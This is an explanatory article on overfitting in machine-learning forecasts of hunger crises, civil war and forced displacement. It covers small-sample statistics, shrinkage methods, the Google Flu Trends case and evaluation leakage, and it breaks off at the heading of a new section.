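# Overfitting in machine-learning forecasts of policy outcomes, and the case for choosing predictors by cause

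## Forecasting policy outcomes from few past cases

Overfitting occurs when a statistical forecasting model fits accidental features of the cases it learned from, and so makes larger errors on new cases than on the old ones. The risk grows when there are fewer past cases and when the model is more flexible. Governments and aid agencies face both conditions when they use machine learning, in which a computer derives a forecasting rule from past examples, to predict hunger crises, civil wars and mass displacement. Famines and new wars are rare, while public databases offer hundreds of variables that might predict them. One proposed safeguard is to limit the variables to those that plausibly cause the outcome or are conceptually linked to it.

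### What agencies forecast, and what they do with it

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale that governments and aid organisations designed together, measures hunger in five phases. According to *What is the IPC?*, a guide from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), households in phase 1 (minimal) meet their essential needs without unusual measures. In phase 2 (stressed), they eat just enough but cannot afford some other essentials. In phase 3 (crisis), they have gaps in food that lead to raised malnutrition, or they feed themselves only by using up the assets they depend on for a living. In phase 4 (emergency), the gaps are large, with very high malnutrition and excess deaths, or households close them only by selling off what they own. In phase 5, people lack food even after trying everything. A district is classified in the highest phase that at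 least 20 percent of its people have reached or passed. Phase 5 across a whole area is called famine, and it also requires acute malnutrition of at least 30 percent and at least two deaths a day per 10,000 people.

FEWS NET's analysts forecast by judgement. Every four months, they follow the eight steps in *How We Make Projections* to project the most likely phase of each area over the coming eight months. Machine-learning systems try to make similar forecasts from a table of data. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether a district will be at phase 3 or worse three, six or nine months ahead. The paper reports that 266 million people in 47 countries faced high levels of acute food insecurity in 2025.

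Phase 3 matters because agencies plan aid for that phase and above, as UN News (2024) reported. Among people in those phases, severity matters too, because there is not enough money to help everyone. The World Food Programme, the UN's food-aid agency, plans to reach 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million in 2026, and says in an outlook carried by allAfrica (2026) that it must put the most severe hunger first. If a forecast places a district one phase too low, the district can lose its priority for aid. Still, people are involved in most of these decisions. Even a famine classification triggers no formal response, as the newspaper Dawn noted when the IPC confirmed famine in Gaza.

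A few schemes tie money to a forecast in advance. For drought in El Salvador, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, watches a seasonal rainfall forecast and has set a threshold that a dry forecast should cross about one year in three (*Anticipatory Action*, 2026). OCHA and its partners arranged $2.5 million beforehand to protect up to 20,000 people. The money comes from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund. Once a forecast reaches a trigger, the fund automatically pays projects it has already approved. A looser threshold would release the money for droughts that never came, while a stricter one would miss real droughts. The trigger uses a weather model rather than a learned model of hunger. Such schemes are also small, making up about 1 percent of international humanitarian assistance in 2025, according to a figure cited by Machefer and colleagues.

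Forecasts of war have traditionally predicted onset, meaning whether a civil war begins in a given country in a given year. Newer systems forecast the amount of violence. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts monthly battle deaths up to 36 months ahead. It does so for countries and for squares of 55 by 55 kilometres in Africa and the Middle East, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*. PRIO (2025) announced a forecast of 4,300 deaths in Sudan in 2026, and the project's leader, Håvard Hegre, offered such figures to governments, the UN and aid organisations for early planning.

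Displacement forecasts serve the agencies that will have to receive people. *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen, 2025) describes a model built at the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, that forecasts one, three and six months ahead. It estimates the risk that people will flee a country at a yearly rate above 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000, and the risk that the flow will suddenly jump. The thresholds follow UNHCR's operations, and the highest is the level at which several agencies must respond. Henningsen wants staff to read the result alongside local knowledge and warns against using it as an automatic trigger. The Danish Refugee Council, a charity, also forecasts displacement, and expects over 4 million newly displaced people by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *Danish Refugee Council warns 4 million more face displacement as aid drops* (2026).

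### A long table with few events in it

Each machine-learning forecast is based on a table in which a row is one place in one period, such as a district in a month or a country in a year. One column holds the outcome, and the others hold predictors (often called "features"), the inputs the model uses to make its forecast. Machefer and colleagues cover 80 countries month by month from 2007 to 2024, with gaps, and sort their predictors into six groups: conflict, disaster risk, farming and climate conditions, the economy, signs of food stress in households, and population. Henningsen's table has 10,074 rows, one per country and month, and 95 predictors, from bread prices to the tone of news about a country's politics. The Danish Refugee Council's model uses 148 indicators from 18 open sources, according to its *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026).

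Only about 3 percent of Henningsen's ten thousand rows, some 300, record a sudden increase in flight. Machefer and colleagues also tried to forecast emergencies (phase 4 or worse) and slides into crisis, and for these the share of positive rows fell below 5 percent in half of their test periods. Civil war onsets are rarer still, occurring in roughly one country-year in a hundred. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, but a war that lasts ten years adds only one onset to the data.

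Even the number of positive rows overstates how much there is to learn from. The useful unit is the episode, meaning one separate occurrence of the thing being forecast. A drought that keeps forty districts in crisis for ten months fills 400 rows but is one episode. In the fifteen years to September 2025, the IPC confirmed famine in Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, Sudan in 2024 and then the Gaza Strip, according to the Global Network Against Food Crises (2025). Two months later the IPC declared famine in parts of Sudan, as NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025) reported. It is a matter of judgement whether this was a sixth famine or a continuation of the fourth, and counting it as a sixth would enlarge the sample by a fifth.

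### Training, and the forecast to beat

Training adjusts a model until its forecasts match the outcomes in past rows, and with few cases the match can be a coincidence. Every famine just listed through the end of 2024 struck a country whose English name begins with S. A model with a column for the first letter of the country's name could have used that pattern to fit the past cases, but the rule would have failed at the next one, in Gaza. No one would include that column, but among 95 or 148 plausible indicators, some will also match a handful of episodes by chance, and nothing in the table shows which ones.

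Analysts check for overfitting by comparing a model's training error with its out-of-sample error, which is its forecast error on cases used neither to fit the model nor to choose it. Overfitting appears as a gap between the two. Analysts can easily overlook that trying twenty models on the same test cases and keeping the best means using those cases to choose the model.

A low out-of-sample error is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the task was. The usual comparison is with the persistence baseline, which forecasts that the next value will equal the last one observed. It needs no training and no predictors beyond the outcome's own past. Because hunger and war change slowly, this baseline is right most of the time, but it can never predict a change, which is what an early-warning office needs to do. Machefer and colleagues therefore also compare their models with it on only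 those districts whose status changed at some point.

### From predictors to a forecast

Logistic regression multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. With predictors x₁ to xₖ, a starting weight b₀ and predictor weights b₁ to bₖ, the sum is z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ and the probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For example, a model of food crises might have a starting weight of −3, a weight of 0.8 on rainfall deficit and a weight of 1.0 on food prices, with both predictors measured in standard deviations from normal. A district in a normal year then has a crisis probability of about 5 percent. With a deficit of 2 and prices up by 1, z rises to −0.4 and the probability to 40 percent. Training looks for the weights that make the outcomes in the training data most probable. An expert can also choose the weights. In *CERES*, Pedersen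 (2026) feeds six streams of data into a logistic model of food crises in 43 countries, using initial weights he set himself. Unless the analyst adds further terms, more rain pushes z in the same direction in a desert as on a flood plain.

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the rows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rainfall deficit is above 1.5, food prices are more than 30 percent above normal, or there were more than ten clashes last month. At each split, training picks the question that best separates crisis rows from the rest. The tree then places a new district in one of the final groups according to its answers. If 9 of the 12 training rows in that group were crises, the tree forecasts a 75 percent chance of crisis. But all nine crisis rows may come from one drought, so the forecast may rest on a single event. For a number such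 as battle deaths, the tree forecasts the group's average. Each tree is trained on a random draw of the rows and chooses each question from a few randomly selected predictors, so the trees make different errors, and the forest averages their forecasts. The model is flexible enough to represent rain helping in some places and harming in others. Gradient boosting, which Henningsen uses, also relies on trees, but grows them one after another, each correcting the errors that remain.

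### Keeping score

Suppose a model forecasts the share of people who will be in phase 3 or worse in each of ten districts. The figures are invented. A district is in crisis if its share reaches 20 percent.

| District | Last observed (%) | Model's forecast (%) | Outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 40 | 45 |
| B | 17 | 32 | 17 |
| C | 29 | 28 | 33 |
| D | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| E | 16 | 16 | 31 |
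| F | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| G | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| H | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| I | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| J | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The root mean square error (RMSE) of the numerical forecasts is the square root of their average squared error, which here is 8 percentage points. Squaring makes large errors dominate the total, and districts B and E alone account for 450 of the 640 squared points.

The model flags districts A, B, C and D, and two of these four are in crisis, so its precision is 2/4, or 0.5. It flags two of the three districts in crisis, so its recall is 2/3, or 0.67. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.57. Accuracy misleads when crises are rare. A forecast of no crisis anywhere would be right about seven of the ten districts, the same as the model.

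Precision and recall both depend on the cutoff for flagging a district. At 35 percent the model would flag only A, with perfect precision and a recall of 0.33. The area under a curve summarizes performance across all cutoffs. The ROC curve plots the share of crises caught against the share of calm districts wrongly flagged, and its area is the chance that a random crisis district has a higher forecast than a random calm one. The model orders 18 of the 21 such pairs correctly, which gives 0.86, while guessing gives 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.76 here, and a forecast without skill would get 0.30, the share of districts in crisis. Henningsen chose between models by the precision-recall area, which suits rare events because many easy calm rows cannot inflate it. When forecasts are probabilities, the Brier score averages the squared difference between the probability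 and the outcome, counted as 1 for a crisis and 0 for none. A forecast of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 if the crisis comes and 0.64 if it does not.

The persistence baseline, which uses the second column of the same table as its forecast, has an RMSE of 5, a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. It matches the model on recall and does better on RMSE and precision, even though it cannot predict change and so misses E, the one district that fell into crisis.

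### Which predictors to admit

An analyst with few past cases and many possible predictors must drop some predictors or otherwise constrain the model to limit overfitting. Causal selection keeps only the predictors that experts judge, or algorithms estimate, to be causes of the outcome. Semantic selection keeps predictors whose meaning relates to the outcome, such as words researchers pick from news reports to forecast food crises. Do forecasts improve when analysts use only such predictors, and if so, why?

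Choosing predictors by cause can exclude useful ones, because a variable can help a forecast without causing the outcome. Skipped meals, for example, are a symptom of hunger that has already begun, and a model without this information may forecast worse than one that has it. It can also be hard to tell why causal selection improves a forecast. Any rule that cuts 95 predictors to ten leaves a model less room to fit chance patterns, so the improvement may come from having fewer predictors alone. Showing that choosing by cause helps requires a comparison with ten predictors chosen another way.

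## How flexible models overfit, and the standard remedies

Linear regression is the easiest model for studying overfitting because the size of the effect has an exact formula. Like logistic regression, it adds up weighted predictors, but here the sum is itself the forecast, for example of the percentage of a district's people in phase 3 or worse. Training chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error on the training cases. Suppose each outcome is a weighted sum of the predictors plus noise with variance s², where noise means everything the predictors do not account for. A forecaster who knew the true weights would have an average squared error of s² on any set of cases. A model that has to estimate the weights has a smaller error on its training cases and a larger one on new cases.

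### How each weight absorbs noise

A straight line has two weights, its slope and its height. When fitted to two cases, it passes through both exactly, so its training error is zero however noisy the outcomes are. With more cases than weights, the fit is no longer perfect, but each weight still absorbs, on average, one case's share of the squared noise. The squared noise in n cases adds up to n·s² on average, so a model with p weights leaves (n − p)·s², and the expected training error per case is s²(1 − p/n).

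The absorbed noise stays in the model as error in the weights, which moves the n forecasts away from the true relation by a total squared distance of p·s². If the same districts had the same rainfall and prices but a new draw of the noise, the error per case would be the new noise, s², plus the model's own error, p·s²/n, for a total of s²(1 + p/n). The gap between this and the training error is 2s²p/n. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) point out in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that this gap is exact for ordinary linear regression.

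An agency forecasts for districts with new weather and new prices, which raises the error again, because a small mistake in a weight does more damage where the predictor takes an unusual value. If the predictors follow a normal distribution, Rosset and Tibshirani's result works out to an error of s²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) on new cases. With 40 cases and s² = 1, the three errors are:

| Weights (p) | Training error | New outcomes, same predictor values | New cases |
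|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.05 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 4.33 |
| 38 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 39 |

The model with 20 weights looks almost twice as good as the model with 4 on the training cases, but it is almost twice as bad on new cases. The table is based on the assumption that the 4 predictors already contain everything useful, so the other 16 only add noise. If those 16 did contain something useful, leaving them out would add error, which statisticians call bias. The error from fitting noise is called variance. Each extra predictor can lower the bias but adds to the variance, and the variance matters more when there are few cases.

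A decision tree has no fixed number of weights, but a more general formula applies to it. For any model, the gap between training error and error on new outcomes depends on how much the forecast for each case changes when that case's own outcome changes. If a tree keeps splitting until every final group holds a single row, its forecast for each training row is that row's outcome, so its training error is zero. The forecast then includes the noise in the old outcome, and a new outcome at the same predictor values has its own noise, so the expected squared error is 2s², the same as for a regression with one weight for every case.

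### Picking the best of many useless predictors

These formulas account for the number of weights in the final model but not for how many predictors the analyst tried. Suppose an analyst has m candidate predictors, none with any connection to the outcome, and keeps the one that correlates with it most strongly. *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression* (Fan, Guo and Hao, 2010) shows that in large samples the chosen predictor's correlation is about √(2 ln m / n). For 1,000 candidates and 40 cases this gives 0.59. The approximation is too high for a sample this small, and the paper's exact distribution gives a typical value of about 0.51. At that correlation, a useless predictor appears to account for about a quarter of the variation in the outcome.

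Even with fewer than a hundred candidates, a useless predictor can correlate strongly with the outcome by chance. If the 95 predictors in Henningsen's displacement model were all useless and independent of each other, the best of them would typically reach a correlation of 0.42 with the outcome over 40 cases and 0.78 over 10. With the number of cases fixed, the strongest chance correlation can get close to 1 as the number of candidates grows, according to *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017).

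Predictors that fit the sample by chance can also displace real ones. Fan and colleagues give an example in which the outcome equals 2 times one predictor plus 0.3 times another plus noise. If an irrelevant predictor happens to correlate at 0.5 with the noise in the sample, a selection procedure may well pick it ahead of the real predictor weighted 0.3. The resulting model then underestimates the noise, so the analyst puts too much confidence in the wrong model.

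Choosing several predictors together makes the problem worse, because each new one can account for noise that the others missed. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) used 47,292 measurements of gene activity from each of 90 people to predict the activity of one gene. A standard procedure selected 25 of these predictors, and the predictions from a regression on those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. They warn that this correlation is weak evidence by itself. They propose comparing it with the best fit that any 25 out of 47,292 useless predictors could reach on 90 people, and treating the discovery as spurious unless it beats that fit at least 90 or 95 percent of the time.

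With enough predictors, a linear rule can almost always fit its training data perfectly. Consider a rule that calls a case a crisis when the starting weight plus the weighted predictors add up to more than zero. To classify 40 cases correctly, it is enough to make this sum +1 for each crisis and −1 for each calm case, which gives 40 equations. A rule with 39 predictors has 40 weights, including the starting weight, so a solution exists barring rare coincidences in the data. In general, n − 1 predictors are enough to fit any labelling of n cases, even if the crisis labels are shuffled at random. With only 19 predictors, a linear rule can still fit half of the roughly one trillion ways to label 40 cases.

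### Ten thousand rows, two hundred cases

All these formulas assume that the n cases are independent, but the rows of a forecasting table are not. Outcomes in districts hit by the same drought rise and fall together. The standard correction comes from trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it for students who learn in seminar groups. If each group has k members and r is the correlation between members of the same group, the study needs 1 + (k − 1)r times as many people as one with independent members. Dividing the number of rows by this factor, called the design effect, gives the effective sample size.

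A table of 10,000 rows in groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, has a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. Its effective sample size is therefore about 200, or two per group. More rows per group would hardly help, since the effective sample size of a group with a correlation of r never exceeds 1/r. At the same correlation, the 400 rows of a ten-month drought in forty districts, treated as one group, have an effective sample size of slightly less than two. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that if all members of a group are identical, the effective sample size is the number of groups.

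Correlation also reduces the effective sample size of a single time series. If each value has a correlation of ρ with the one before, N values are equivalent to about N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, an approximation used in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025). Ten years of monthly hunger figures with a month-to-month correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about three independent values. The same problem affects satellite images, the source of many rainfall and vegetation predictors. Young (2026), in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, proves that when the correlation between pixels extends over r pixels, an n-by-n image holds on the order of n²/r² independent samples. An image of a million pixels with a correlation range of 50 therefore holds only hundreds of independent samples. Young also proves that no learning algorithm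 can get around this limit.

The design effect applies in full to predictors that have the same value across a group, such as a country's inflation rate. The effect is smaller for predictors that differ between districts, such as the number of local clashes, because districts in the same group can be compared with each other. But many predictors in hunger and conflict models vary mostly by country and season.

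Treating related rows of data as independent cases makes the risk of overfitting look much smaller than it is. With 20 predictors, the error on new cases would exceed the noise by 0.2 percent if there were 10,000 independent cases, but by more than 10 percent if there were only 200.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case of a search through too many predictors is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate how much flu there was in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported the official figures, the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks.

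For *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues took weekly counts of 50 million common searches and tested each search as the only predictor of the CDC's figures in nine regions, fitting 450 million models in all. They ranked the searches by how well each matched weeks left out of the fitting, averaged across the regions. Then they added up the top searches, trying different numbers of them, and found that the top 45 best matched the left-out weeks. The final model had one weight and was trained on 1,152 points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions. Its average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.90 in training and 0.97 over 42 later weeks that had played no part in building it.

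In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer and colleagues wrote that the developers had weeded out seasonal searches unrelated to flu, such as those about high school basketball, and that this should have warned them of overfitting. Ginsberg and colleagues report no removal by hand. Searches about high school basketball ranked among the top 100 but below the cutoff of 45, which the team had set using the left-out weeks. The team chose not to filter searches by topic beforehand, partly because irrelevant searches at the top of the list would have exposed a faulty method. The top 45 all concerned flu or related illnesses. Of the next 55, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and accuracy dropped steeply when the model included the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

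Basketball searches ranked high because the basketball and flu seasons both fall in winter. The 128 weeks covered four winters, and anything that rises every winter would match all four in every region. Leaving out some weeks could not expose the problem, because those weeks came from winters too. Chance alone does not explain the high ranking, because the best of 50 million random series would correlate at only about 0.5 with 128 independent weeks in one region, and matching all nine regions would be much harder.

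In spring 2009, a new strain of flu, H1N1, began to spread outside the usual season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a joint evaluation by Google and the CDC, found that the model's correlation with the official figures fell to 0.29 during the first wave, from March to August. The model also underestimated flu over the whole pandemic period. Nearly half of its search volume came from searches about complications of flu, including the misspelling "pnumonia", and people made fewer of those searches than the earlier relationship between searches and flu implied. Google's team had tested the model on one held-out flu season and found no sign of overfitting.

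Google refitted the model in September 2009 with data from the first wave, and the new version correlated with that wave at 0.945, partly because it was trained on that data. Its correlation of 0.985 with the second wave, from August to December, is a better sign, against 0.916 for the old model. The new version put much more weight on searches about symptoms of flu itself.

Later the errors went the other way, and by Lazer and colleagues' count, Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the official figure. Google also placed that season's peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. A simple projection from CDC figures a few weeks old had smaller errors than Google's model. Lazer and colleagues thought the most likely cause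 was a change to Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest searches about flu treatments to people who had typed in something more general. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used, and it can cause errors even in a model that has not overfitted.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think the service's reputation suffered too much. Earlier critics had compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, which weren't available at the time because doctors' reports keep arriving for weeks. Outside the 2012–13 season, Google's average squared error was 2.5 times that of the CDC's first, partial figures, and in 2012–13 it was more than 30 times as large. Kandula and Shaman then used a random forest to correct Google's newest estimate from seven numbers, the CDC's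 three latest figures and Google's four latest estimates. This cut Google's squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13, which made the estimates more accurate than the CDC's first figures. A random forest is far more flexible than Google's model, which had a single weight, but this one chose from seven predictors instead of 50 million.

### When to leave out a real effect

The simplest remedy is to drop predictors, which can improve a forecast even when they have real effects. Suppose the outcome rises by 0.1 when a predictor rises by one standard deviation, the noise has a variance of 1, and there are 40 independent cases. The estimated weight will be right on average, but it will vary from sample to sample with a variance of 1/40, so its expected squared error is 0.025. It will have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. Dropping the predictor sets the weight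 to 0, which reduces the squared error to 0.1², or 0.010, so the forecast is better on average without it.

The two errors are equal when the effect is √(1/40), or about 0.16. For smaller effects, dropping the predictor gives a better forecast than keeping it with its estimated weight. The threshold falls as cases accumulate, but an effect of 0.1 is worth keeping only with more than 100 independent cases. The calculation is the same whether or not the predictor causes the outcome. With 40 cases and 20 uncorrelated causes, each with an effect of 0.1, keeping them all adds at least 0.50 to the forecast error, while dropping them all adds 0.20. The correct model, which includes every true cause, would therefore forecast worse than the average outcome of past cases.

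The analyst can also use shrinkage, which means multiplying a predictor's estimated weight by a number between 0 and 1 instead of keeping it in full or dropping the predictor. The forecast then absorbs less noise but also uses less of the real effect. In the example, the best multiplier is 0.29, which reduces the added squared error to 0.007, lower than with either keeping or dropping the predictor. For 20 such predictors, the added error is 0.14.

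The best multiplier depends on the true effect, which nobody knows. If the true effect were 0.5, multiplying the estimate by 0.29 would give a squared error of 0.13, five times that of the unadjusted estimate. Shrinkage helps when the amount of shrinkage suits the typical size of the effects.

### Ridge and lasso

Two standard methods shrink all the weights at once by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes. Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The lasso instead uses the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The analyst sets λ, and a larger value shrinks the weights more.

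If the predictors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, ridge multiplies every weight by n/(n + λ), which shrinks the weights but never makes them exactly zero. Under the same conditions, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by λ/(2n), and any weight smaller than that becomes zero. With 40 cases and λ = 8, the lasso turns an estimate of 0.5 into 0.4 and removes a predictor with an estimate of 0.08. Ridge therefore suits outcomes with many weak causes, while the lasso suits outcomes with a few strong ones.

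Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, gives the standard argument for how large λ should be. If the true weights are normally distributed around zero, the best λ for ridge is the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights. In the example with weak effects, the noise variance is 1 and the typical squared effect is 0.01, so λ is 100 and the multiplier is 40/140, or 0.29, the same as before. In practice, analysts usually try several values of λ and keep the one with the smallest error on left-out rows. If those rows belong to the same drought as the training rows, they will choose too small a penalty. This is a form of leakage, which means that training or model selection uses information that would not be available when forecasting.

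When an analyst picks the best predictors and then estimates their weights without shrinking them, the search itself adds to the overfitting. The lasso also makes up for this by shrinking the weights of the predictors it keeps. Rosset and Tibshirani report that, for the lasso with a fixed λ, the expected gap between training error and error on new outcomes is 2s² times the expected number of predictors kept, divided by n. This is the same gap as for a regression with that many predictors chosen in advance.

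Another way to limit overfitting is to choose predictors using one half of the cases and estimate their weights using the other half. A predictor that matched the noise in the first half by luck will probably not match it in the second, so its estimated weight will be close to zero. Fan, Guo and Hao found in simulations that doing this twice, swapping the halves the second time, and averaging the results largely removed the error in their estimate of the noise. However, each step uses only half the cases, which is a large loss with 40 cases and probably too large with 10.

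Forecasts of refugee migration show how much the choice of penalty can matter. In *Forecasting refugee migration with high-dimensional covariate space*, Qi, Sîrbu and colleagues (2026) forecast monthly asylum applications by Somalis in European Union countries from conditions in Somalia's districts, such as drought, soil moisture and conflict. They had only 48 months of data and many more possible predictors, since each district contributes several and each predictor can act after a different delay. They used the elastic net, which mixes the ridge and lasso penalties, and compared two ways of choosing λ. One maximizes the share of the outcome's variation that the model accounts for in the training data. The other maximizes that share multiplied by (T − 1 − k)/(T − 1), where T is the number of training months and k the number of predictors kept.

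With 24 training months, the multiplication gives a score of 0.38 to a model with 12 predictors that accounts for 80 percent of the variation, and 0.52 to a model with 3 predictors that accounts for 60 percent. In the Somali data, choosing λ by the second rule gave a worse fit to the training months, but it cut the average error of the point forecasts on unseen months by 40 percent. That reduction is relative to a rule that rewards overfitting, so it is weak evidence of how the model would compare with a persistence baseline.

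### Averaging trees

A random forest limits overfitting by averaging its trees, which helps more when their errors differ more. If each tree's forecast has variance v and any two trees' forecasts have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/B). With ρ = 0.3 and 500 trees, averaging removes about 70 percent of the variance. More trees would hardly help, because almost all the remaining variance comes from the correlation between trees. Drawing rows and predictors at random helps by lowering ρ.

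Training each tree on a random sample of rows helps much less when the data cover few episodes. The sample is typically drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37 percent of the rows. But a drought that fills 400 rows will almost never be left out entirely, so every tree trains on every drought and fits the same chance patterns. Drawing whole episodes instead of rows helps, because with six episodes, each one would be missing from about a third of the trees. Averaging the trees still adds no information about episodes beyond those six.

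### Pooling countries

Forecasters can also add cases by training on many countries together, which helps to the extent that the countries resemble each other. The amount of data per country varies greatly. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022) note in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* that the displacement records of the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, included 120 rounds of measurement for Iraq by March 2021 and only 5 specific to natural disasters for the Philippines.

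Suppose each round were an independent case with a noise variance of 1, and the effect of some predictor varied between countries with a variance of 0.04 around a common average. Using the common average as the estimate for every country, which is full pooling, gives an expected squared error of 0.04. Using only a country's own data gives an error of 1/5, or 0.2, for the Philippines and 0.008 for Iraq, so full pooling would improve the estimate for the Philippines but make Iraq's worse. The best estimate for each country combines the two, with 83 percent of the weight on Iraq's own data and 17 percent on the average, and the reverse for the Philippines. This is partial pooling, which is ridge regression with the coefficients shrunk towards the common average instead of towards zero. Pretrained tabular models, which have already been trained on many other tables, extend the idea beyond the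 countries in the analyst's own data.

The calculation assumes that the two countries' effects are draws from the same distribution, but displacement by a typhoon and displacement by a war may have nothing in common. Qi and colleagues reject full pooling for this reason. In their view, migration models that use one set of weights for every pair of origin and destination countries exaggerate how people respond to economic and climatic conditions. They instead fit a separate model to each flow, which leaves very few months of data for each model, and rely on the penalty to control overfitting.

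### When very flexible models do not overfit

Neural networks often have far more weights than training cases, fit the training data perfectly and still forecast well. In the table above, the error rises sharply as the number of weights approaches the number of cases. Once the number of weights passes the number of cases, the error on new cases comes down again, even in linear regression. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the usual training methods pick the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The more predictors there are, the smaller that sum can be, and the error falls. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

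The second descent does not always produce a useful model. Suppose there are again 40 cases, a noise variance of 1, and four predictors that together account for half of the variation in the outcome. A model with just those four has an expected error of 1.11 on new cases, and forecasting the average every time has an error of 2. If the analyst adds 56 useless, uncorrelated predictors and takes the perfect fit with the smallest weights, the error is 3.44. With 396 useless predictors it is 2.01. This largest model is no better than forecasting the average, because it spreads the real effects so thinly over 400 weights that almost nothing of them is left.

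Very large models do well when the predictors are strongly correlated, so that a few underlying patterns account for most of their variation and most of the outcome. The model then learns those patterns almost as a small regression would, and it fits the noise using the many minor variations, which has little effect on forecasts for new cases. This requires many more independent cases than important patterns. Machefer and colleagues use six groups of predictors for food crises, which suggests at least six important patterns, about as many as there were famines in the past fifteen years.

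Rows from the same episode also share noise. The 400 rows from one drought are off in the same direction, so a model that fits them all exactly applies that drought's chance effects to its forecasts for every district with similar weather and prices. If each row had independent noise, the errors from fitting every row exactly would tend to cancel.

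## How evaluation can hide overfitting

Analysts use test scores to choose the penalty, the number of predictors and the type of model, so these remedies for overfitting work only if the test is sound. Leakage makes a test unsound, because overfitting to the leaked information raises the test score instead of lowering it. Flexible models gain the most, since they can pick up more of the leaked patterns. Researchers also tend to publish a new model when it beats an older one, which favours models whose advantage comes from a leak.

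Leakage is common. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists 22 papers that reported leakage in 17 fields, from medicine to computer security, and together identified 294 affected studies. The authors' running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts can't be used to estimate an overall error rate, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. They are also probably too low, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

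Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. The examples below are invented.

| Type of leakage | Example in a forecast of hunger |
|---|---|
| No separate test cases | An analyst scores the model on the same district-months it trained on |
| Preparing the data before splitting it | An analyst fills gaps in price records using the whole table |
| Choosing predictors before splitting | An analyst keeps the ten predictors that best match hunger across all years |
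| Duplicate rows | A district appears twice under two spellings, once in training and once in the test |
| Illegitimate predictors | The model uses the number of people who received famine relief in the month it forecasts |
| Training on the future | A model tested on 2016 has trained on 2018 |
| Related training and test cases | Neighbouring districts in the same drought fall on both sides of the split |
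| Unrepresentative test cases | An analyst tests only in peaceful countries, then forecasts for war zones |

### Tuning and scoring on the same folds

Cross-validation is the usual way to test a model when data are scarce. The analyst randomly divides the rows into, say, ten equal parts, called folds, then trains the model on nine and scores it on the tenth. The analyst repeats this until every fold has been the test once, and the average score estimates performance on new cases. Analysts also use cross-validation for tuning, choosing settings such as the penalty λ by their average scores.

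Reporting the best average score as the model's expected performance tends to overstate that performance, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 0.09 too high on average. When the scores come from the same folds, their errors are usually positively correlated, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

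In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg demonstrated such errors by generating 2,000 cases, 5 percent of them positive, and 90 predictors unrelated to the outcome. No model can truly do better on such data than an area of 0.5 under the ROC curve and 0.05 under the precision-recall curve. A random forest scored close to those values on 500 separate test cases and in correctly run cross-validation.

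Then they discarded negative cases until the two classes were the same size, a common treatment for rare events. When they did this before making the folds, every score came out too high. The test folds were now half positive, and even a forecast without skill has a precision-recall area of about 0.5 on such folds. The correct order is to make the folds first and balance only the training folds. Testing a tuned model on its own training cases also gave scores far above the true ones.

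### Leaks before and across the split

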